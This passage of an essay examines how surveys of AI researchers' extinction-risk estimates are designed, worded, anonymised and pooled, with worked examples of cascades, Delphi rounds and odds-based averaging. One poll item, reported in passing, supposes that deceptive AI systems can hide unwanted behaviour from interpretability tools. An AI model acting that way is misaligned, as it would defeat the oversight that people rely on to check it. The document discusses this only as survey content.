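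The team used these disagreements to list possible work, including research on cooperation, better monitoring of what AI systems can do, and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). In a later review, the survey's author wrote that the team was doing basically everything on the list, though it might have chosen the same projects without the survey.

In 2023, Bensinger tried a public format called the AI Views Snapshot. He thought people arguing about AI online focused too much on which side others were on, and he wanted people to state specific beliefs instead. His chart listed claims about "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. People gave their own probability for each claim and could also mark other probabilities that a reasonable, informed person might hold. The chart had no separate unsure option, but one participant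 marked every probability as reasonable for a claim he thought nobody could settle.

Because people signed their charts, others could ask them about their answers. Audrey Tang, then a minister in Taiwan's government, gave STEM+ AI a 99% chance of existing by 2035 but only 1% by 2100. When a reader asked about the apparent contradiction, she explained that she expected human scientists to improve so much that AI would no longer surpass them. In an anonymous poll, her answers would probably have been recorded as a mistake.

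Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, runs the largest of these polls. It began in June 2026 with *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026), in which forum readers marked how far they agreed with each statement. In the second round, in July, a panel of researchers answered privately before readers voted. One CaML announcement gave the panel's size as 15, but *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) gives 14, and the published results name 14. Readers cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements.

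The second-round scale had 11 points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no unsure option. CaML acknowledges that it can't distinguish uncertain voters from those with a considered view near the middle. In the first round, one voter commented, "Unsure, don't know enough to agree or disagree".

The instructions could also confuse participants. In the first round, an organiser explained that full agreement meant "definitely true" and 30% disagreement meant "probably not", which puts an even chance at the midpoint. In the second round, participants read that "% agree is your % credence". Someone who gives a statement a 30% chance could take this literally and choose "30% agree", but under the first explanation the right choice is about "40% disagree". If enough people did this, the average could show agreement with a statement that most voters think is probably false.

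| Exercise | Scale | Was "unsure" allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's survey, 2021 | Any probability | No, but people could comment |
| Conjecture staff, 2023 | Probability | No separate option; one person rejected the premise |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Probability | No separate option reported; people could comment |
| DeepMind alignment team, 2022 | Agree to disagree | Yes, as "unclear" in the middle |
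| AI Views Snapshots, 2023 | Probability, plus other reasonable probabilities | No separate option |
| Community Polls, second round, 2026 | 11 points, disagree to agree | No; people could skip or choose the middle |

The panel and the readers sometimes disagreed. Most readers (84%) agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was almost evenly split. Asked whether extra work should go to preventing suffering on an enormous scale rather than to existential risk, the panel averaged +1.2 and the readers −1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5. A commenter pointed out that about half of the panel worked mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering, which is not true of alignment researchers in general, and CaML accepted the criticism. The disagreement should therefore not be treated as one between experts and amateurs.

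### One item, several claims

Respondents with similar views can give different answers if an item combines several claims. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that somebody must use AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a large task that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. One member of the DeepMind team mostly agreed, but thought a slower strategy on a human timescale would probably be enough. Another chose "unclear", reasoning that the dangerous period has to end but that people could end it without using an AI for such an act. A third disagreed if "pivotal act" meant a single dramatic action rather than anything that ends the dangerous period. Their views seem quite close, but a table of ratings would show one agreeing, one unclear and one disagreeing.

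The DeepMind team noticed a similar problem throughout the exercise. Members often accepted an argument as stated but did not think it made disaster much more likely, and many then chose a rating near the middle. The report says it would have been better to collect two scores, one for the statement and one for what it implies about risk. A person could then fully agree that some problems appear only in dangerous systems, and separately say that researchers can study similar problems safely beforehand.

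Several people in Bensinger's 2021 survey explained how much their answers depended on how they read the question:

| Answer given | The uncertainty about the question | Answer on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, research question | Does the research effort include building the AI itself? | About 30% |
| 50%, misalignment question | Does it count if nobody ever builds advanced AI? | About 15% |
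| 56%, misalignment question | Does it count if an AI disobeys people whose own aims are harmful? | 38% |
| 96%, misalignment question | Does it count if the developers don't care what the AI does? | 85% |

These people had not changed their minds about AI. The second respondent's two answers differ by more than the gap between Bensinger's mean and that of Carlier and colleagues. The phrase "drastically less" was also ambiguous. Bensinger was willing to call the loss of a tenth of the future's value an existential catastrophe, while some readers thought the phrase meant losing most of that value.

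In the Community Polls, people with opposite views could give the same answer. One first-round statement read "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining", the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The researcher Michael Dickens called it the wrong question because he expected any successful method to look completely different from today's. An organiser replied that "disagree" covered both people who think later training is enough and people who think alignment needs an entirely new approach. The first group may think alignment is fairly manageable and the second may think it is beyond current methods, so a high level of disagreement would be weak evidence of how hard voters think alignment is.

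Brazilek and colleagues added footnotes in the second round to define some of the terms, but the wording still caused problems. One voter at first read a statement about benchmarks backwards. Another disagreed that animal suffering would end after human-level AI arrived, but would have answered differently if the statement had said "most" suffering. Vasco Grilo declined to answer because his views could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He recommended making every question precise enough for a forecasting site. An organiser agreed that precision mattered but thought it might make the polls harder to take part in.

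Bensinger's Snapshot had the same weakness, though its claims looked more precise. One claim was that the first STEM+ AI would disempower humanity within three months. A reader pointed out that this combines two predictions: that AI will become powerful very quickly, and that it will be misaligned. Someone who thinks these are independent and gives each a 30% chance should answer 9%. Someone who also thinks they are independent, but gives the first a 90% chance and the second 10%, should give the same answer, even though these two people would probably recommend very different policies.

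### Anonymity in a small group

Removing names may not make a poll anonymous. In a team of eight, colleagues may recognise a person from their job, opinions or way of writing. Bensinger's chart showed each respondent's organisation by colour and type of work by shape, which could be enough to identify someone in a small office. The DeepMind team sorted the ratings for each argument from agree to disagree, so no column belonged to one person, but readers also cannot tell whether the people who accepted one argument accepted another.

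A poll's published result can reveal something about each person's answer. Conjecture reported that no answer was below 10%, so readers know that every employee who gave a number said 10% or higher.

One solution is to let chance determine some of the answers. Suppose 100 employees each toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they believe, and those who get tails say truthfully whether they put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. If 70 people say yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other 20 come from the roughly 50 who answered truthfully, so about 40% of the staff put the risk at 10% or more. No individual "yes" reveals a belief, but the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The method fails in small teams, where anonymity is hardest to protect, because the standard error is too large (over 30 points in a team of eight).

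Anonymity also has a drawback for readers, who can't look up who gave which answer. One commenter on the summit poll put little credence in anonymous AI safety "experts". CaML's panel was a compromise, since its members answered privately but agreed to have their names listed.

### Pressure in both directions

People may understate their concern for fear of looking foolish or alarming others. Bensinger thought a researcher who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely sounds like a doomsday prophet. He thought some may also keep quiet to avoid starting a panic or being accused of starting one. He also suspected that if the first few people to give public estimates happened to be optimists, pessimists could feel out of place and be less willing to speak.

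In other groups, people might be embarrassed to give a low number. An employee who puts the risk at 2% in a company where the median estimate is 70% may wonder whether colleagues will question her commitment. The reader with the database admitted that he was tempted to favour higher estimates because they made his own work on AI risk seem more important. A person might therefore give a lower number to a journalist and a higher one to a colleague without being fully candid with either.

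Working for an AI company adds financial pressures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will have to describe their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones, before going public. That could make staff more careful about what they say in public. But critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, so an alarming statement can look self-interested too.

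### Coxon's claim and Hubinger's number

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

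Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. The figure of over 10% within a decade, which L'Express attributed to Coxon, comes from Hubinger's post, quoted by Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, then about four years away, whereas Hubinger's forecast covered ten years.

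Coxon had less reason than most employees to exaggerate for money. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This makes his sincerity more credible, but he could still have misjudged how widely his colleagues shared a view. He may have talked mostly with worried people, who may also have been more willing to confide in him.

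Jacob Coxon's account also suggests that his colleagues differed. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, citing a Wall Street Journal interview, reports his view that many OpenAI staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it operated under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

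An anonymous poll of Anthropic's staff could test part of this by measuring how many employees give extinction by 2030 at least a 1%, 10% or 50% chance. These thresholds matter because an employee who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both endorse Coxon's phrase "could kill us all".

A poll could also measure whether people hold back. The organisers could randomly ask half the staff to sign their answers for publication and let the other half answer anonymously. Clearly higher numbers from the anonymous group would be good evidence that publicity lowers stated estimates. If the two groups gave the same answers, it could be because people speak candidly in public or because they don't trust the promise of anonymity. Mistrust would be understandable after September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic over the odds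 that researchers give.

Coxon's claim that individual executives and senior researchers speak differently in public and in private would be much harder to confirm. A test would have to match each person's anonymous answer to their press statements, which would end the anonymity. A company also has too few executives for a reliable comparison of two random groups. And Coxon described fear, which a probability may not capture. An executive who consistently puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still sound calm in an interview and frightened over dinner.

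A staff poll misses anyone who has already left. Fortune reports that Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to continue. If 55 employees put the risk of extinction at 10% and 45 put it at 2%, the median is 10%. If 20 of the more worried group then resigned, the median in the next poll would fall to 2%, although nobody had become less worried.

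## Hiding or showing other people's answers

A researcher who fills in a poll on extinction risk may already know what her colleagues think. Organisers can't prevent that, but they can hide other people's answers until she has given her own, hide the running tally while the poll is open, and withhold the final results once it has closed.

Withholding other people's answers stops respondents from copying them, and the ESPAI does this by having everyone answer alone. Hiding the running tally also makes the result harder to manipulate. If four people have given an average of 10% and a fifth person thinks the risk is 15%, she can raise the mean to 15% by writing 35%. Without the tally, she wouldn't know how far to exaggerate. Organisers who watch the tally may also be tempted to send another reminder when they dislike the result and close the poll when they like it.

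Final results can't affect the round they come from, so organisers hold them back for other reasons. Bensinger, for example, let readers predict the results first in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*. Published results can, however, influence the next round. The 2023 ESPAI invitations linked to earlier surveys, so respondents could look up the previous median of 5% before giving their own estimate, though it is unclear how many did.

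### Independent impressions

An independent impression is what a person would believe from her own reasoning, before giving weight to what others think. Some forecasters call her belief after adding that weight an all-things-considered view. Other people's arguments can still shape an independent impression. Her estimate is still an independent impression if she raises it because a colleague convinced her of a danger she had overlooked, but not if she raises it only because a colleague she respects said 30%.

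A researcher making a decision should usually rely on her all-things-considered view, since other people may know things she doesn't. But a poll that collects such views can count one person's reasoning several times. In this invented example, researcher A speaks first and the other three each move halfway towards her number.

| Researcher | Independent impression | Answer after hearing A |
|---|---|---|
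| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 2% | 16% |
| C | 4% | 17% |
| D | 6% | 18% |
| Mean | 10.5% | 20.25% |

A's reasoning has a quarter of the weight in the first mean but five-eighths in the second, because half of each colleague's answer now comes from her. Someone who saw only the last column might think four researchers had separately concluded that the risk was well above 10%, when three of them had first put it at 6% or less. If a fifth researcher then deferred to this apparent agreement, A's reasoning would count again.

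Private answers don't remove every shared error. If respondents have all read the same mistaken essay, they can make the same mistake even when they answer separately. In a small field where most people read the same few authors, this may be a bigger problem than letting respondents see the tally.

### How two early answers can decide the rest

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a group of sensible people can all copy a wrong answer. In their model, people choose between two options one after another, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not why. This can start an information cascade, in which people copy earlier answers and so stop adding information of their own.

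In a hypothetical example, eleven researchers say in turn whether an alignment method will work. Each starts out thinking "yes" and "no" are equally likely, then gets one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time.

1. The first researcher follows her evidence and says, for example, "yes".
2. The second also says "yes" if his evidence agrees. If it points to "no", the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
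3. The third has now heard "yes" twice. Even if her own evidence points to "no", she should say "yes". Her evidence cancels the first answer, and the second answer still favours "yes" slightly, although it may have come from a coin toss. She would put the chance of "yes" at about 57%.
4. The fourth realises that the third would have said "yes" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was and also says "yes", as does everyone after him.

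The first two answers therefore often settle the matter.

| First two answers | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) | 59.5% |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) | 19.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ | 21% |

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two start afresh. The first two agree in 79% of cases, and in 19.5% of all cases they agree on the wrong answer. These proportions are the same for every later pair, so the group settles on the wrong answer 19.5 ÷ 79, or 24.7%, of the time.

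If the eleven researchers had voted privately, each following their own evidence, the majority would have been right 92.2% of the time. When they answer in sequence, the majority is right only about 75% of the time, hardly better than a single researcher. Adding more people would make the private vote more reliable but would barely improve the sequential one, because nearly all the extra answers would copy earlier ones.

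The figure of 24.7% applies if the second researcher tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced. If he follows his own evidence instead, the group goes wrong only 15.5% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.58). Real people may also trust their own evidence more than they should under the model. *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey, Rogers and McKelvey, 2007) found that people in long laboratory sequences often broke away from a cascade.

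The most important assumption is that people can answer only yes or no. If the researchers gave percentages, the third would say 70% if her evidence pointed to "no" and 93% if it pointed to "yes". The others could work out which way her evidence pointed, and the eleventh researcher could use all eleven pieces of evidence.

Polls on extinction usually ask for percentages, so a strict cascade is unlikely. But respondents can't easily work out the evidence behind a colleague's 10%, especially if she has rounded it or partly copied it from someone else. Broad answer categories, such as the 40–60% option in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, hide still more of that evidence. Seeing colleagues' percentages can therefore still lead people to overestimate how many of them were reached independently.

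### Experiments in which people saw each other's estimates

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density. The students worked in groups of twelve, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

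When students could see what the others had said, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. An organiser who saw only the last round might have concluded from the close, confident answers that the group had learned something.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) had a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They asked 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In some groups, everyone saw the average answer of the same number of other people before revising their own, and the group's mean became more accurate. In other groups, everyone else saw the answer of one central person. The mean then moved towards that person's estimate, which improved accuracy only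 when the estimate lay in the direction of the true value.

We can reconcile these results by looking at who changes their answer. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 100, 200 and 300, so the mean guess is 200.

| Who moves halfway to the mean | New estimates | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 150, 200, 250 | 200 |
| Everyone except the person who said 100 | 100, 200, 250 | 183 |
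| Everyone except the person who said 300 | 150, 200, 300 | 217 |

The estimates move closer together in every row, but the mean improves only if the most accurate person holds firm. In the groups where Becker and his co-authors gave everyone equal influence, people with better first estimates tended to revise less. The Zurich students also had equal access to each other's answers, so equal influence alone doesn't guarantee improvement. Perhaps their accuracy was less related to how firmly they held their views, or groups of twelve were too small to show a modest gain.

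We don't know whether the people who hold firm on extinction risk are the accurate ones. Someone guessing how many sweets are in a jar may have a good idea of how carefully she counted, but a researcher forecasting extinction has never had feedback on such a forecast, and she may hold firm because she is stubborn or has already stated her number in public. Many workplaces also resemble the groups with one person at the centre, because everyone knows what the director thinks.

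### The Delphi method

The Delphi method is meant to let people exchange reasons without the pressure of a meeting. Participants answer privately, the organisers return an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the participants may then revise. In an early test at RAND, published in 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. The highest answer was at first a hundred times the lowest, but by the end it was about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether the experts had converged on the right number.

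The study of 272 AI experts published in June 2026 ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The aim, according to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, was to find clearer areas of agreement and disagreement. In later rounds the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, summaries of its comments and the comments themselves. For the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own, they saw an AI-generated summary followed by twelve full comments.

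Some experts changed their ratings after reading this material. One wrote that other people's comments had clarified where the pollution of public information happens, and rated the companies that deploy AI as primarily responsible for it. Others kept theirs. One of them, who considered every group highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." A third expert used the feedback to point out that the question did not make clear whether to count all the harm done by a biased system or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI.

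The main results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* do not compare the rounds, so they don't show how far ratings moved overall. Someone might be able to calculate this from the team's published data, but the movement would be hard to interpret. The form filled in people's earlier answers, which saved time but let anyone who didn't want to reconsider leave the old rating in place. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If those who felt they disagreed with the group were more likely to leave, the remaining experts would seem to agree more even if nobody had changed their mind.

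Anonymity protects people from pressure by a powerful colleague but not from pressure to agree with the majority, since a histogram shows everyone how far they are from it. The experts saw the ratings and the reasons together, so an increase in agreement could come from good arguments or from conformity. A future study could randomly split the panel, showing one half only the reasons and the other half both the reasons and the histogram.

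### Eighteen risks above 10%

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it could cause in the five years to 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. The main scenario, "business as usual", assumes that governments and organisations continue what they already do but take no further measures against AI risks. In that scenario, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

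The study defines catastrophe much more broadly than extinction. Its definition includes more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion even if nobody dies, and harm to society on the scale of "authoritarian lock-in". A second scenario assumes that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical efforts to reduce the risk |
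|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The definition is so broad that it is hard to tell what a given number means. One expert may have been thinking of a pandemic and another of the total cost of online fraud. At least one seems to have used the wrong threshold, since a comment on false information mentions a "catastrophic $20B level", a fifth of the study's figure. The feedback rounds should help to correct such mistakes, but only if somebody notices them.

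NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also misread the result, reporting that the experts saw a 10% chance of AI causing catastrophic harm, as though they had estimated a single overall probability. The 10% is a threshold that 18 separate risks passed. The panel put the chance of the most likely catastrophe at 21.5%, so the chance of at least one can't be lower than that. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the study did not estimate an overall probability, and it notes that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so 85% isn't reliable either.

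### What withholding costs

People who answer alone can't correct each other's mistakes. The superforecaster who misread the LEAP question about rapid progress might have noticed his error if he had seen a colleague's explanation before the survey closed. If people answer privately first and then get feedback, they have a chance to catch such errors, and the survey still has a record of what they originally thought.

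Withholding final results creates a different problem, because the answers become out of date. Grace and colleagues collected the 2023 ESPAI answers in October of that year and released a paper on 5 January 2024, less than three months later. The December 2024 answers did not come out until September 2026, about 21 months later.

In July 2025, AlexChalk asked forum readers for a survey from 2024 or 2025 because the ones he knew were getting old (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Two days later, Grace replied in the thread that the 2024 results "should be out soon". They were published about 14 months after that.

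A survey can become dated while it is still open. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The institute gave the current figure as 1.5 hours, based on measurements by the research organisation METR. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Anyone who answered after that could have had important evidence that earlier respondents lacked.

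How much a delay matters depends on what readers want to know. After insiders' warnings filled the news in September 2026, Portfolio used the December 2024 answers to argue that researchers' fears were nothing new. The age of the data helps that argument, because the respondents can't have been reacting to those warnings. But it is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know what researchers think now. AI Impacts labels the results as its 2024 survey, but a headline about a "new survey" can easily omit the year.

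A long delay before publication can also cause mistrust, because outsiders can't tell slow analysis from reluctance to publish an unwelcome result. The ESPAI team did publish, and I see no sign that they were reluctant. An organiser can reduce suspicion by announcing a publication date before seeing any answers.

### An order of steps for a poll

An organisation that wants both independent impressions and the benefits of discussion could proceed as follows.

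1. Test the wording on a few people. Then announce when the poll will close, when the results will come out and what they will include.
2. Ask everyone privately for their independent impression, with a sentence or two of reasons. Hide the tally from everyone, including the people who decide when to send reminders.
3. Close the round and save the answers, so that nobody can revise them later.
4. Send everyone the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons, and clear up any misunderstanding of the question.
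5. Hold any discussion at this point, with the most senior people speaking last.
6. Ask for a second private answer. Show each person her first answer beside an empty box, and ask whether a change came from an argument, from other people's numbers or from having misread the question.
7. Publish both sets of answers, with the dates on which people gave them.

The XPT also collected individual forecasts before its participants began to argue. The organisers of the Harvard event polled the audience before and after it, and the mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%. If there is time for only one round, it should be the private one, since people can discuss the question later but can't easily reconstruct what they thought before they heard the others.

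## Combining many answers into one figure

Forecasters use the term "pooling" for combining many answers into one figure. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. An analyst using standard methods and correct arithmetic could report anything from 0% to 13.2%.

### Five ways to pool

In the table, p stands for a person's probability and n for the number of people.

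| Pool | Formula | Result for the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer in order of size | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n | 13.2% |
| Trimmed mean | The arithmetic mean without the k lowest and k highest answers | 5.3% (k = 1) |
| Geometric mean of odds | O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p ÷ (1 − p); the pool is O ÷ (1 + O) | 3.5% (recording 0% as 0.1%) |
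| Extremised geometric mean of odds | O^d ÷ (1 + O^d), with d greater than 1 | 0.7% (d = 1.5) |

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. A single 0% would make the product zero, so the table records it as 0.1%, or 1 to 999. The other answers are 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Multiplying 999 × 99 × 19 × 9 × 1 gives about 16.9 million, and the fifth root of that is 27.9, so the combined odds are 1 to 27.9, a probability of 3.5%.

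Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power, which moves the result away from 50%. With a power of 1.5, odds of 1 to 27.9 become 1 to 147, or 0.7%.

### What each pool assumes about shared information

The arithmetic mean is the right way to combine answers if one person has the correct probability and nobody can tell who. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the answer is half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

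The two methods can differ much more than that. Suppose one engineer gives a footbridge a 50% chance of collapsing today and another gives it one in a million. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 0.1%, while the arithmetic mean gives 25%. The bridge is too risky to cross for anyone who can't tell which engineer is competent.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when every answer contains some evidence, because a very low answer may reflect something that only one person knows. In its 2024 reanalysis of ESPAI forecasts, AI Impacts compares the answers 1% and 10% with the answers 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one expert's estimate is ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This larger drop is an advantage if the expert has good evidence for 0.1%, but a weakness if she is overconfident.

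The geometric mean of odds also has a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose all five researchers read a new report and agree that it doubles the odds of extinction. The pooled estimate then rises from 3.5% to 6.7%, whether the analyst combines the answers before or after the researchers update on the report. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Doubling the odds of the pooled 13.2% gives 23.3%, but doubling each researcher's odds first gives a mean of 19.3%.

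Extremising assumes that people know different things. Suppose three researchers start from even odds, and each finds a piece of evidence that moves her to 70%. If they all found the same piece, the group knows no more than any one of them, and the pooled estimate should be 70%. If they found three unrelated pieces, the combined odds are (7 ÷ 3)³, or a probability of 92.7%. The median and both kinds of mean would give 70% in either case. The correct exponent is 1 if their information overlaps completely and 3 if it doesn't overlap at all, and most real groups are somewhere in between.

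The median and the trimmed mean limit the influence of the highest and lowest answers, such as a 50% from someone who had no idea, without assuming anything about who knows what. But the median can also fail to reflect real information. If the researcher who said 10% discovered strong evidence and changed her answer to 99%, the median would still be 5%.

### Scores on questions with known answers

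Researchers can test these pooling methods on questions whose answers are now known. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues did this with forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The extremised geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, and the version without extremising beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. In 1978, David Seaver had found little difference between the unextremised version and the arithmetic mean when 11 groups of four people answered general-knowledge questions. Their probabilities were between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two methods give similar results.

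The pools rank in much the same order on Metaculus forecasts. The table gives their average Brier scores on 899 yes-or-no questions, where lower is better. About 36% of the questions resolved "yes", so a forecaster who answered 36% every time would have scored 0.230.

| Pool | Every forecast counts equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
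| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

How the forecasts were pooled mattered less than how old they were. Even the arithmetic mean, with more weight on recent forecasts, beat every method that weighted old and new forecasts equally, except the one that extremised away from 36%. That method had an unfair advantage because it used the 36% figure, which nobody knew until the questions had resolved.

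Choosing the exponent after seeing the outcomes can cause a similar problem. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden (2021) derived an exponent from theory instead. They assumed that each additional forecaster adds less new information than the one before, and found that the safest exponent approaches 1.73 as the group grows. On the Metaculus questions, their method did as well as the best fixed exponent chosen in hindsight. In a test on 847 questions, an exponent of 2.5 did slightly worse than no extremising when every forecast counted equally.

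### Why these scores are weak guidance for extinction

Nobody can check how accurate a combined forecast of extinction is, so the evidence has to come from other questions, and the ones tested so far are very different. For example, more than a third of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes". If everyone's answer is between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by no more than 3 percentage points. The difference is much greater, in relative terms, when some answers are 0.1% or 1%, as they often are for extinction.

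Extremising is especially hard to justify here. Satopää's team found that the best exponent for their questions was between 1.16 and 3.92. The five researchers' combined figure is 2.1% with an exponent of 1.16 and about 1 in 470,000 with an exponent of 3.92.

Even the direction in which to adjust the pooled estimate is uncertain. Ordinary extremising moves it away from 50%, as if everyone had started from even odds. On Metaculus it worked better to move away from the usual share of "yes" outcomes, but extinction has no usual share. If the researchers had all started from 1%, a pooled estimate of 3.5% would mean that their evidence had raised their estimates. An exponent of 1.5 should then raise the pooled estimate to 6.3%, whereas ordinary extremising would lower it to 0.7%.

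Analysts could also give more weight to people with good track records. Suppose the researcher who said 1% has the best record on short-term questions and gets half of the total weight, with the other half divided equally among her colleagues. The arithmetic mean falls from 13.2% to 8.6%. If the researcher who said 50% has the best record instead, the mean rises to 27%.

Weighting of this kind is reliable only if skill on short-term questions carries over to questions about extinction. In the XPT, the AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters', so the choice of weights would largely determine the combined figure.

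### What to do with a zero

A probability of exactly 0% means no evidence could change the person's mind. Most people who write it probably mean something weaker. They may have rounded down from 0.4%, had a far smaller number in mind, or wanted to reject the question. According to a comment under the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a few experts and superforecasters in the XPT gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly 0. The commenter thought they might have meant a very low value.

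An analyst who uses the geometric mean of odds has to choose that value for them.

| How the analyst treats the 0% | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 8.1% |
| Records it as 0.5% | 4.7% |
| Records it as 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Records it as 0.0001% | 0.9% |
| Keeps it as 0% | 0% |

If the analyst keeps all five answers, the median is 5% and the arithmetic mean is between 13.2% and 13.3%, whichever value she picks.

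A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because the effect depends on the share of answers that are zero. Recording those zeros as 0.0001% instead of 0.1% divides the pooled odds by about 1,000^z, where z is that share. If one answer in five is zero, the odds fall by a factor of 4. If one in ten is zero, they fall by half, whether the survey has 20 respondents or 2,000.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* gives the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the general extinction question in the 2023 ESPAI as 0% to 70%. At least about one researcher in twenty must therefore have answered 0%, or a figure that rounds to it. If the share was exactly one in twenty, the two ways of recording zeros would give pooled odds that differ by a factor of 1.4, and a larger share would widen the gap.

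AI Impacts had the same difficulty with the forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work. For almost any year, some respondents gave probabilities of practically 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, a single 100% makes it infinite, and having both makes it undefined. Analysts can avoid this by winsorising, which replaces the most extreme answers with less extreme ones. Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the reanalysis, considered this too subjective for a headline result because the choice of limit affects the result so much.

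He did use winsorising to compare the pools. When every forecast below 10% was replaced with 10% and every forecast above 90% with 90%, the geometric mean of odds was roughly equal to the arithmetic mean of the original forecasts. Similarly, raising the three lowest answers in the five-answer example to 10% gives a geometric mean of odds of 14.7%, close to the arithmetic mean of 13.2%. An analyst who chooses the arithmetic mean therefore treats 0%, 1% and 5% almost as the same answer.

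Survey organisers could reduce the guesswork by asking anyone who enters 0% to choose between "less than 1 in 100", "less than 1 in 10,000", "less than 1 in a million" and "impossible", though the list might influence the answers.

### Two camps, or one group in doubt

Even a well-chosen combined figure can't show how people's answers differ. Three groups of ten researchers could each have an arithmetic mean of 20%. In the first, five people say 1% and five say 39%. In the second, all ten say 20% and feel fairly sure. In the third, all ten say 20% but would accept anything from 2% to 60%. The first group could learn most by finding out why its two camps disagree, while the third needs better evidence.

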